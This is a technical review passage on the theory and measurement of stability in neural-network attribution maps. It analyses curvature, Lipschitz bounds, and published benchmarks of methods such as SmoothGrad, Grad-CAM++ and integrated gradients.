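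One study compared six attribution methods and a random control on three tabular datasets about credit risk, bail and income. It trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, then altered each of 100 test rows 50 times. SmoothGrad was the most stable method on the representation and output versions of the stability measure, by 12.7% on average.

The percentage change exaggerates changes in small scores. A score that rises from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as a change of 1,000%, even if another feature in the map scores 10. A more basic limitation is that $D$ is the same for every method, given the same model and altered input. Dividing by it cannot change which of two methods' attributions changed more on that input, and only gives more weight to altered inputs that barely affected the model. Relative stability is therefore better suited to comparing models than to isolating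 what a method contributes.

Both approaches also infer a model's behaviour from its outputs, but a model can behave differently at two inputs that give the same output. The model $f(x)=x^2$ gives 0.01 at both −0.1 and 0.1, but its slope is −0.2 at −0.1 and 0.2 at 0.1. The gradient map is correct at both points, yet relative output stability and OSR would both penalise it for the difference.

It may not be possible to give each method a single share. Elangovan and Ting argue that stability belongs to the pair of model and method, because the network with the highest overlap is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Their evidence is weak, since LayerCAM has higher overlap than Grad-CAM++ on all three networks, and they did not equalise how far fine-tuning moved each network. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues gives better evidence. Judging by the medians, Grad-CAM++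 is 0.7 times as sensitive as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and 8.5 times as sensitive on ViT-B/16. No single number for the method can describe both results, so a theory has to identify the property of the model that triggers the method's weakness.

### 3. Rank the methods

Most stability theorems give upper bounds on how much the map can change. Comparing upper bounds alone doesn't show which method is more stable, because a bound can be high either because the method is unstable or because the proof gives a loose bound. Suppose one theorem shows that method A has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, and another shows that method B has one of at most 2. Both theorems would still be correct if the true constants were 0.1 for A and 1.5 for B, which would make A 15 times more stable.

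In their survey of the theory, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) mistakenly treat a higher upper bound for some removal-based methods as a sign of weaker robustness. They also point out that theoretical comparisons mostly stay within one family of methods, so they don't cover many of the practical choices.

To show that method A is more stable than method B, a theory must prove an upper bound on A's constant that is below a lower bound on B's. A better upper bound for A is not enough by itself, because even if A's constant is at most 0.5, B's could be 0.2. Also proving that B's constant is at least 1.2 would establish the ranking.

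Searches for damaging perturbations already supply lower bounds for particular networks, and a lower bound is one of the two bounds needed to rank two methods. For example, if moving the input by 0.1 changes B's map by 0.12, then B's constant on that network is at least 1.2. But observing this bound doesn't explain B's instability, which the theory has to derive from a property of B.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound for SmoothGrad with unlimited samples:

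$$L\le\frac{h_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

Here $h_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the model's gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The paper proves that C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, converges to the same map as SmoothGrad, so the same bound applies to it. Any difference between them in practice must come from sampling, which the bound does not cover. The bound also does not show that SmoothGrad is more stable than the plain gradient. For a linear model with a gradient of length 3, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a bound of 15, but both methods return the same map at every input, so both true constants are zero.

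### 4. Give constants that are small enough

A bound can also be too large to exclude anything. Two maps of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so a Lipschitz bound above 20 doesn't limit the largest change that perturbations of up to 0.1 can cause. Such bounds are common when a proof multiplies one constant per layer. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 640 million.

The number of features can cause the same problem. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) guarantees, with at least a certain probability, that the maps of two nearby inputs differ by no more than λ times the distance between the inputs. The guarantee applies only when λ is at least $CL\sqrt d$, where $L$ describes how steep the model is, $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is another constant. The factor $\sqrt d$ is 3 for a table with nine columns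 and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. In experiments, the measured probability was higher on average than the guaranteed one for every combination tested. This is consistent with the theorem, but a correct guarantee can still greatly understate how stable the maps are.

How far a bound exceeds the measured value depends on the proof. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) reports bounds on attribution error, rather than stability, that were 250 to 1,000 times larger than the measured errors. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on relative input stability was much closer, exceeding the measured values by 233% on average. That is still far too loose to detect an advantage like the 12.7% they found for SmoothGrad, though they call the bound tight. Their bound also converts one relative stability metric into another, so the change in the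 attribution map appears on both sides and cancels, which means the bound would apply equally to random scores.

### 5. Exclude the constant map

A method that returns the same map for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero. It meets any upper bound on that constant and ranks first in any stability comparison, but its map gives the user no information about the model. If a theory's explanation of why a method is stable would apply equally well to this constant method, the theory has not shown that the stability is worth having.

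This is a practical concern. RISE, the most stable method in the 2026 benchmark, also produces by far the flattest maps, and Kiourti and colleagues found SmoothGrad to be the second most robust method but the least faithful. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) proposes measuring stability together with sensitivity to the output being explained. For example, if different features support "cat" and "dog", the maps for those two classes should differ. The paper suggests that adjusting a setting, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, can achieve both properties.

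Requiring the map to depend on the class rules out a method that always returns the same map, but not one that returns a fixed map for each class, such as the top-left corner for every cat and the bottom-right corner for every dog. A theory therefore also has to show that the map changes when the model changes substantially.

### 6. Predict what happens when the supposed cause changes

An explanation is easy to find when the results are already known. Nishankar and colleagues trace the near-zero denominator in Grad-CAM++ to attention that densely connects the whole image. This would explain why the method is unstable on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S but not on Swin-B or PVT-v2. However, they count PVT-v2's attention as local, although it covers the whole image at a reduced resolution.

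Their comparison also changes several things at once. Nishankar and colleagues computed the CAM maps from the input to the last attention block for ViT-B/16, but from the final feature map for the other backbones. The backbones range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. The difference could come from the attention, the layer, the size or some combination. A direct test would replace the global attention in ViT-B/16 with windowed attention and keep everything else the same. If the proposed cause is right, Grad-CAM++ should become about as stable as Grad-CAM.

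*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) comes closer to this standard. It varies the learning rate and the type of attention. For softmax attention, its theory predicts that the sensitivity of the attribution maps varies with how far the attention is from uniform. For an unnormalised alternative, it predicts that a smoothing side effect of training makes the maps more robust. The measurements agreed with both predictions. But the theory covers only the plain gradient, and the experiment changes the model rather than the attribution method, so the paper helps explain differences in stability between networks but not between methods.

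Cases where the stability ranking of two methods reverses between networks are especially useful tests of a theory. Integrated gradients is less stable than the plain gradient on six of the eight backbones and more stable on the other two. A theory in which averaging always helps is wrong about the six, and a theory in which multiplying by the input always hurts more than averaging helps is wrong about the two. A successful theory would identify a measurable property of the network that determines which effect is larger, then predict the result for a ninth backbone.

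### An experiment that would meet all six

A decisive experiment would test every method on every model under every perturbation, changing one property at a time. The models could be versions of one small vision transformer that differ only in activation function or attention range, with the same size and training data and similar accuracy. Training each of four versions five times would give 20 networks.

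Researchers would compare pairs of methods that differ in a single ingredient, with a constant map and random scores as controls. They would test every method with the same random noise, an adversarial search with the same budget, and the same small changes to the weights. They would scale each map to length 1, keep the signs, and report the median and maximum of at least two distances. They would also record how much the model's outputs and gradients changed, and check that the maps change when they choose a different class and when they randomise the weights.

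Before running anything, they would publish predictions such as these:

| Change, with everything else fixed | Supposed cause | Prediction if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Replace ReLU with a smoother activation | Low gradient smoothness | The gradient becomes more stable, and SmoothGrad's lead shrinks |
| Reduce SmoothGrad's noise towards zero | Averaging over a region | SmoothGrad's lead disappears |
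| Give LIME and RISE the same masks | The choice of masks | The gap between them closes |
| Keep Grad-CAM++'s denominator away from zero | Division | Its gap to Grad-CAM closes on ViT-B/16, with little change on ResNet-50 |

Each prediction should specify which method is more stable and by how much. Where a theorem gives an upper bound on how much the more stable method's attributions can change, researchers can calculate the bound for each network and compare it with the largest change found for the other method. If the bound is lower, it proves the ranking on that network.

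Predicting in advance which method will be more stable also makes the statistics much simpler than in the benchmark, which had to allow for 55 possible pairs of methods. If two methods were equally stable, the chance that the predicted one would score higher on all 20 networks would be about one in a million, or somewhat more because the networks share their training data.

### The case for guarantees that rank nothing

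Someone could object that these requirements undervalue worst-case guarantees. A hospital with one model and one attribution method may not care how that method compares with others. It needs to know that an imperceptible change to a scan cannot change the attribution map by more than a tolerable amount. An upper bound can establish this, but a failed search for a damaging perturbation cannot, because an attacker who searches harder may find one.

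A guarantee can even be a good reason to choose the less stable method. Suppose the hospital can tolerate a Lipschitz constant of up to 2.5. Method A has a proven bound of 10 and B has a proven bound of 2, so only B is known to qualify. B is the right choice for a hospital that needs proof, even though A's true constant is 15 times smaller. This is a strong argument for proving upper bounds to decide which method to trust, but it doesn't explain why one map moves more than another. It also depends on the fourth requirement, since a bound above 2.5 wouldn't help the hospital.

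Strict guarantees can be too demanding to be informative. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) considers guarantees, like those of Xue and colleagues, that revealing more features will not change the model's prediction. For a LIME explanation of a vision transformer, the strict guarantee fails when more than two features may be added. The paper proposes reporting the share of possible additions that preserve the prediction. This share distinguishes an explanation that fails for one addition in a thousand from one that fails for half of them. However, an attacker would search for the one addition that changes the prediction.

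## Gradient smoothness: how the model's curvature moves the map

Low gradient smoothness is the most developed explanation for unstable attribution maps. It applies most directly to the plain gradient method, because a gradient map can change only if the model's gradient changes. For other methods, how well it explains instability depends on how they use the gradient.

### The Hessian relation

Each score in a gradient map depends on the whole input, so it has slopes of its own. The slope of feature $i$'s score with respect to feature $j$ is the second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$, and the Hessian $H$ is the square table of all these second derivatives. If the input moves by a small step $\delta$, the map moves by approximately the Hessian times the step:

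$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H(x)\,\delta$$

For the product model $f=x_1x_2$, the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. The map at (3, 4) is (4, 3). Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds (0, 0.1) to the map, making it (4, 3.1), so only the score for $x_2$ changes.

A small step changes the gradient map most when it points along the eigenvector of the Hessian whose eigenvalue $\lambda$ has the largest absolute value. The map then changes by $|\lambda|$ times the length of the step, so its local Lipschitz constant approaches $|\lambda|$ as the radius shrinks. This is an equality, whereas most stability theorems give only an upper bound. But it also means that attributing the gradient map's instability to high curvature comes close to restating the observation. A useful theory has to explain where the curvature comes from and what would reduce it.

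The relation also shows how worst-case noise differs from random noise. If one eigenvalue dominates, a step in a random direction typically changes the map by only $|\lambda|/\sqrt d$ times the step's length, where $d$ is the number of features. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 1/388 of the change caused by the worst step of the same length. Real Hessians usually have many large eigenvalues, so the gap should be smaller in practice, but it still helps explain why the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size.

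### The same step at two sharpness levels

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with an adjustable sharpness $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big)$$

The slope of $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes through zero, and a higher $\beta$ makes the rise more abrupt. The second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$. Suppose the model is $f=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1)+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2)$, and the input moves from (0.01, 1) to (−0.01, 1), a step of length 0.02.

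| Sharpness | Map at (0.01, 1) | Map at (−0.01, 1) | Turn | Change predicted by the Hessian at (0.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.7311) | (0.4975, 0.7311) | 0.27° | 0.005 |
| 1000 | (0.99995, 1) | (0.00005, 1) | 45° | 0.0009 |

The model's output falls by exactly 0.01 whether the sharpness is 1 or 1000. The attribution map barely changes at a sharpness of 1, but at 1000 the first feature loses almost all of its score.

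The last column shows a weakness of the Hessian relation. At a sharpness of 1 the prediction is correct. At 1000 the actual change is almost 1, about 1,100 times the prediction, because nearly all the curvature lies between the two points and the Hessian at the starting point misses it. The exact formula averages the Hessian along the whole step:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)=\Big(\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,dt\Big)\,\delta$$

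A safe bound must therefore use the highest curvature anywhere along the step. Here that is 250, which gives a bound of 5, while the actual change is about 1.

### Kinks and depth

ReLU is the limit of softplus as the sharpness goes to infinity. The output surface of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Within a piece, the Hessian of the class score is zero and the gradient map is constant. When the input crosses into the next piece, at least one unit switches on or off and the map jumps. "High curvature" in a ReLU network therefore means that the kinks are large or close together, which can't be determined from the Hessian at a single point.

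Depth increases the effect of each switch. The gradient with respect to a pixel adds up contributions from every path of active units between that pixel and the output, so switching one unit off removes all the paths through it. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that in plain ReLU networks with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls exponentially with the number of layers, until the gradients resemble white noise. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the correlation halves with each layer, which leaves about 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, make the decline much slower.

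This identifies a source of curvature and implies that a deep network without skip connections should have less stable gradient maps than an equally deep network with them. However, the analysis covers untrained networks, and training could remove kinks or add them.

### Maps made to order

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far an attacker can exploit this. Earlier attacks had only tried to disrupt the map. Dombrowski and colleagues chose a target map $h^t$ in advance and searched for an altered image $x'$ that would produce it, by minimising

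$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the attribution map and $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs. The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs close to their original values, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

They tested six methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and two variants of backpropagation. For each method, they altered 100 random ImageNet images to make each one's attribution map match a target, the map of another image. For example, one altered photograph of a dog had the attribution map of a cat. After a few thousand steps of gradient descent, the maps closely resembled their targets and the images still looked like the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by about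 a thousandth. The attack worked comparably on three other architectures, including a ResNet and a DenseNet, so skip connections do not prevent it.

The search relies on how the map responds to each pixel, which depends on the network's second derivatives, and these are zero for a ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a sharp softplus during the search, then tested the finished images on the original network. This worked, which suggests that a sharp softplus approximates the kinks well enough to locate them.

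### Curvature along a surface of equal output

Because the attack leaves the output almost unchanged, Dombrowski and colleagues analysed movement along a level set, the surface of all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the surface bends, the gradient's direction turns as the input moves along it. The principal curvatures measure how fast it turns when the input moves in different directions. They are the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.

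The level sets of $f=x_1^2+x_2^2$ are circles. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 1/2, so moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The general theorem limits the change in the normalised gradient $n=\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|$, where $g$ now stands for the output of the predicted class:

$$\|n(p)-n(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value near $p$, $\beta$ is the softplus sharpness, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The distance $d$ is geodesic, meaning the length of the shortest path along the surface.

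The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus, that both inputs lie on the same level set, and that the nearby part of that level set is connected. It also assumes that the gradient's length stays above some positive minimum, because normalising the map can create instability where the model has little curvature. For example, the Hessian of $f=x_1^2+x_2^2$ has eigenvalues of 2 everywhere, but on a circle of radius 0.001 the gradient's direction turns by one radian for each 0.001 of movement along it.

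The bound has limited practical use for two reasons. The value of $C$ is unknown, so nobody can compare the right-hand side with a tolerance. Stability tests also measure straight-line distance, which can be much shorter than the geodesic distance in the bound. On a semicircle of radius 0.01, the ends are 0.02 apart, but the gradients there point in opposite directions. Dombrowski and colleagues use the difference between the two distances to explain how nearly identical images can have completely different maps.

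Lowering $\beta$ lowers the theorem's bound, so the paper proposes computing the map from a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with a soft softplus, with a sharpness of around 1. For the manipulated images, this restored the original maps. Attacks aimed directly at the softened copy were also less effective. The paper proves that, for a one-layer network, the replacement is equivalent to averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise, much as SmoothGrad does. It takes one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50.

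The drawback is that the map then describes a different function from the one that makes the prediction. At a sharpness of $\beta = 1$, softplus returns 0.69 for an input of zero, where ReLU returns 0. The error accumulates across layers. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) calculate that $n$ successive softplus functions turn zero into $\log(n+1)/\beta$, which is 2.8 for $n = 16$ at the same sharpness. They remove this drift by subtracting a constant from softplus so that it passes through zero.

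### A bound based on steepness

The gradient map's stability depends on how fast the model's steepness changes, so a limit on the steepness itself does not guarantee it. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) try to bound the map's instability without using curvature. The first theorem in their paper, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, states that if the model's output has a local Lipschitz constant $L$, then the gradient map's Lipschitz constant is at most a fixed multiple of $L$. This cannot be true in general. The slope of softplus never exceeds 1, so $L$ is at most 1 at every sharpness $\beta$, but the Lipschitz constant of its gradient can be as high as $\beta/4$.

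The problem is a hidden division by distance. No gradient in the neighbourhood is longer than $L$, so two gradients differ by at most $2L$. The Lipschitz constant divides this difference by the distance between the inputs:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}\le\frac{2L}{\|x'-x\|}$$

For $L=1$, the right-hand side is 20 at a distance of 0.1 and 2 million at a distance of one millionth. The right-hand side stays bounded only if the worst altered input stays at least some minimum distance away. In a ReLU network, the worst input can lie just across the nearest kink, in which case the left-hand side is also unbounded.

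Wang and colleagues' comparison with SmoothGrad depends on the same step. They conclude that SmoothGrad has a lower bound than the plain gradient when its noise level $\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{rF/L}$, where $r$ is the radius and $F$ is the largest output. This condition follows from comparing their SmoothGrad bound, $2F/\sigma^2$, with $2L/r$, which assumes the worst input is at the edge of the neighbourhood. Even with a correct bound for the gradient, comparing two upper bounds would not show which method is more stable.

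Part of the argument still holds for max-sensitivity, which does not divide by distance. The plain gradient's max-sensitivity is at most $2L$, so the gradient map of a model with a gentle slope cannot change by a large absolute amount. The map could still reverse direction, though, and a user who normalises it would then see a complete change.

Their third theorem uses the right quantity, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, and bounds the change in the gradient by this eigenvalue times the radius. But it relies on the first-order approximation at the original input, so for the softplus model at a sharpness of 1000, the bound is 0.0009, but the actual change is almost 1.

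Wang and colleagues add the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian to the training loss to make models smoother. A ReLU network's class scores have zero second derivatives almost everywhere, so they use the Hessian of the loss. This is not zero because the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities is curved. With two classes, this Hessian is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. That factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network more confident or less steep, without removing any of the kinks in its class scores.

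The penalty still made the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients harder to attack by nearly every measure on 500 CIFAR-10 images. It protected them about as well as adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. This is good evidence that training affects stability, but weaker evidence that kinks caused the instability.

### Lowering curvature without losing accuracy

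A more convincing test would lower the measured curvature while keeping the network's accuracy the same. Srinivas and colleagues come closest to this. They measure normalised curvature, the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, which stays the same if the model's output is multiplied by ten. For a small input step, the map's relative change is at most about the step length times the normalised curvature.

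They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The standard version used a softplus with a sharpness of 1000 to imitate ReLU. The low-curvature version learned its sharpness under a penalty and limited how much each layer could amplify its input. Another version added a penalty on the gradient's length.

| Network | Gradient length | Hessian size | Normalised curvature | Accuracy |
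|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 270.9 | 77.4% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% |
| Gradient penalty only | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% |

The combined version had 10.7 times less normalised curvature than the standard network. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, its gradients were about ten times as stable as the standard network's. The size of this improvement matches the theory. Accuracy did not change, so a loss of predictive ability cannot explain the improvement, and much of the standard network's curvature was evidently unnecessary for the task.

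The strict version of their bound is much looser than this approximation. It is the product of the step length and the maximum curvature, multiplied by the exponential of that product. Even using the standard network's average curvature instead of the maximum, the bound on the relative change for a step of 0.1 is about 16 trillion. The experiment therefore supports the claim that instability rises in proportion to curvature, but it gives no usable guarantee.

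### Learning rate and activation function

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* reports that training with a higher learning rate makes gradients smoother and takes less computation than other methods. The explanation starts with the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. Suppose the loss for a single weight $\theta$ is $\tfrac12a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta a$, so training settles only if $a$ is below $2/\eta$. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers this limit from 20 to 10. Training at a high rate therefore ends in flatter regions of weight space.

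A further inequality connects the weights to the inputs. A network's sensitivity to its input, multiplied by a factor $c$, cannot exceed its sensitivity to its weights. The paper's Proposition 1 combines these steps to conclude that, on average, a higher learning rate leads to an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no greater. It assumes that:

- training uses a constant learning rate and has nearly converged
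- the loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs, which is false at the kinks of a ReLU network
- the factor $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises, which the paper checked on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits

Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. In the proof, the input curvature equals $(2/\eta-e)/c$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $e$ is the total slack in the inequalities. According to the proof, the slack shrinks as the learning rate rises, but a smaller $e$ makes the curvature larger. With $c=1$, a slack of 15 at a learning rate of 0.1 gives a curvature of 5, and a slack of 3 at a rate of 0.2 gives a curvature of 7. The proof therefore shows that a higher learning rate lowers the upper bound on curvature, but not that it lowers the curvature itself. The proof also approximates the Hessian using only first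 derivatives, so the bound is actually on steepness.

The case for the learning rate therefore depends on the experiments. The paper trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, and stopped training at matched values of the training loss. The ViT used the higher rate everywhere except in its final classifier, because training was otherwise unstable. An attack then searched for the largest change in the direction of each gradient map. Sensitivity is the distance between the maps before and after the attack, with both scaled to length 1, minus a very small penalty for changing the output.

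| Network version | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Higher learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |
| Smoother activation during training | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Smoother activation after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
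| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |

On ResNet-50, the higher learning rate reduced the average turn of the map from about 35 degrees to 6, and accuracy improved. On the ViT, the turn fell less, from about 6 degrees to 4. Training ResNet-50 with a smoother activation helped just as much as the higher learning rate, which the explanation based on kinks would predict.

Swapping the activation after training, as in Dombrowski and colleagues' repair, reduces ResNet-50's accuracy on ten classes to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The resulting maps appear perfectly stable, but they come from a network that can no longer classify its inputs. The repair still uses the original network for predictions, so its users would not see this loss of accuracy, but their explanations would come from a copy that might be just as inaccurate, at least on a network as deep as ResNet-50.

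The attack results may also be unreliable. The same broken network had a sensitivity of 0.13 under random noise, higher than under attack, although a worst-case search should find at least as large a change as noise of the same size. Either the random perturbations were larger or the attack failed. Failure is plausible because the attack took only ten steps. It was also weaker on the networks that still used ReLU, because the second derivatives it followed came only from the softmax and contained no information about kinks. The higher learning rate reduced ResNet-50's sensitivity sixfold under attack but only by about a third under random noise, from 0.23 to 0.15, and the smaller reduction is probably more reliable.

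The benefit also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the higher rate reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.24. On STL-10, which has little training data, the sensitivity of a small vision transformer fell only from 0.69 to 0.65.

### Adversarial training and smoother feature maps

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied whether adversarial training has hidden drawbacks. For each of three image datasets, they trained one network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an added block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. They computed gradient and integrated gradients maps for 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly.

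Adversarial training made the maps more similar before and after Gaussian noise, and adding the blurring block made them more similar still. But relative output stability, which divides the map's change by the change in the logits, got worse. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the gradient's score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 with adversarial training, then fell to 11.77 with blurring. On CIFAR-10 the three scores were 2.33, 2.55 and 2.54, so blurring barely lowered the score.

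Bhusal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of stability, but it could be partly a product of the metric. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its outputs steady, which shrinks the metric's denominator, the change in the logits. If noise changes both the map and the logits half as much as before, the metric stays the same, and if the change in the logits shrinks by a larger factor than the change in the map, the metric gets worse.

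The networks also differed in accuracy, which fell on Imagenette from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with blurring. Bhusal and colleagues also infer lower curvature from the design of their method and report no measurement of it in the main text. Their results show that training changes stability, but not how much of the change is due to curvature. The test by Srinivas and colleagues is stronger on both points.

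### From differences between models to differences between methods

Curvature is a property of the model, so it can explain why the same method is more stable on one network than on another. Attention and normalisation layers bend the output surface, as do the kinks of ReLU. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the plain gradient was far less stable on ViT-B/16 (2.69) than on ResNet-50 (0.77), although vision transformers normally use a smooth activation and ResNets use ReLU. A direct test would be to measure the curvature of all eight backbones and check whether it ranks them in the same order as the gradient's stability scores.

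Two methods applied to the same network face the same curvature. It can explain a difference between them only if they respond to it differently. Bhusal and colleagues derive bounds that show such a difference for a model with a single unit, $f(x)=h(w\cdot x)$. If $K$ is the largest curvature of $h$, $S$ is its steepest slope and $x'$ is the baseline, the Lipschitz constants are at most

$$K\|w\|^2\quad\text{for the gradient}$$

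$$S\|w\|+\tfrac12K\|w\|^2\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for integrated gradients}$$

For a linear model, $K$ is zero, so the gradient never changes, but integrated gradients still varies with the input. The bounds are less informative when the curvature is high. For example, with one feature, the integrated gradients score is $f(x)-f(x')$, which changes no faster than the model's output, even at a sharp kink.

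Moving the first kink in the softplus example to 3 gives the model $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1-3)+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2)$. The table shows how far each map turns when the input moves from (3.01, 1) to (2.99, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline for integrated gradients.

| Method | Sharpness 1 | Sharpness 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27° | 45° |
| Gradient times input | 0.38° | 72° |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44° | 0.57° |

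The gradient is the most stable of the three methods on the smooth model, but integrated gradients is the most stable by a wide margin on the sharp one. This is because its path starts far from the kink and only the last 0.01 of it in $x_1$ crosses to the other side. Changing one property of the model reverses the ranking, and a theory of the benchmark's mixed rankings would need results of this kind.

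Integrated gradients loses this protection when its path runs alongside a kink. For $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ with a zero baseline, the attribution map is (1.01, −1) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 0) at (0.99, 1), although the output changes by only 0.01. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same failure with two nearby points on either side of a ridge. In their test on 200 ImageNet images, perturbations designed to disrupt the plain gradient also disrupted integrated gradients, more than they disrupted smoothed gradients. Whether integrated gradients is more stable than the plain gradient should therefore depend on how sharp the kinks are and the angle at which its paths meet them.

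The ResNet-50 results in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* are consistent with part of this. Under attack, the standard network's sensitivity was 0.61 for the gradient and 0.10 for integrated gradients. Under random noise, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.20. In the earlier tests too, integrated gradients was hard to attack but had no consistent advantage under noise. But its score here was again lower under attack than under noise, so some of its apparent resistance may come from a weak attack.

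Curvature explains much less about LIME and RISE, which never compute a gradient. They rely on the model's outputs, and the model's steepness limits how much a small change in the input can change those outputs. The benchmark also tested both methods on the same eight networks, yet LIME was among the least stable and RISE among the most stable.

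## Locality: how much of the model's behaviour a method consults

Locality is one reason two methods might respond differently to the same curvature. The gradient uses a single point, SmoothGrad uses a cloud of points around it, integrated gradients uses the line from the baseline to that point, and occlusion uses a few distant inputs.

How much of the model's behaviour a method consults can't alone explain how stable it is. If consulting more always made a method more stable, the gradient would be the least stable of the four, but in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, integrated gradients and occlusion had slightly worse average ranks than the gradient.

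### Four methods at one kink

The model $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ has a kink along the line $x_1+x_2=1$. Moving the input across this line from (0.5, 0.51) to (0.5, 0.49), a step of 0.02, lowers the output from 0.01 to 0. In the table, the baseline is (0, 0), and SmoothGrad averages over an unlimited number of copies of the input, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature.

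| Method | What it consults | First map | Second map | Change per unit of input change | Change relative to the first map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One point | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 70.7 | 100% |
| SmoothGrad | A cloud | (0.528, 0.528) | (0.472, 0.472) | 4.0 | 11% |
| Occlusion | Distant altered inputs | (0.01, 0.01) | (0, 0) | 0.71 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | A line | (0.00495, 0.00505) | (0, 0) | 0.35 | 100% |

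The gradient map changes by $\sqrt2$, and dividing by 0.02 gives 70.7. For SmoothGrad, the noise in the sum $x_1+x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.141, so 52.8% of the first input's noisy copies fall on the active side of the kink, compared with 47.2% of the second's. Occlusion gives each feature of the first input a score of 0.01, because removing either one switches the unit off. The integrated gradients path crosses the kink near its end, so the slope is 1 along only 0.01/1.01 of its length, about 1%, and the scores are that fraction of 0.5 and 0.51.

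Integrated gradients is 200 times as stable as the gradient and 11 times as stable as SmoothGrad when measured by absolute change, mostly because its scores are small. The first map has a length of only 0.007, so the absolute change is small even though the map drops to zero. A user viewing a normalised overlay would see two equally important features become a blank image.

Averaging along the path cannot prevent this, because the scores of integrated gradients must add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. When the output changes, the scores must change by at least as much in total. If the output changes by most of $f(x)-f(x')$, the relative change in the scores is large however smooth the path is.

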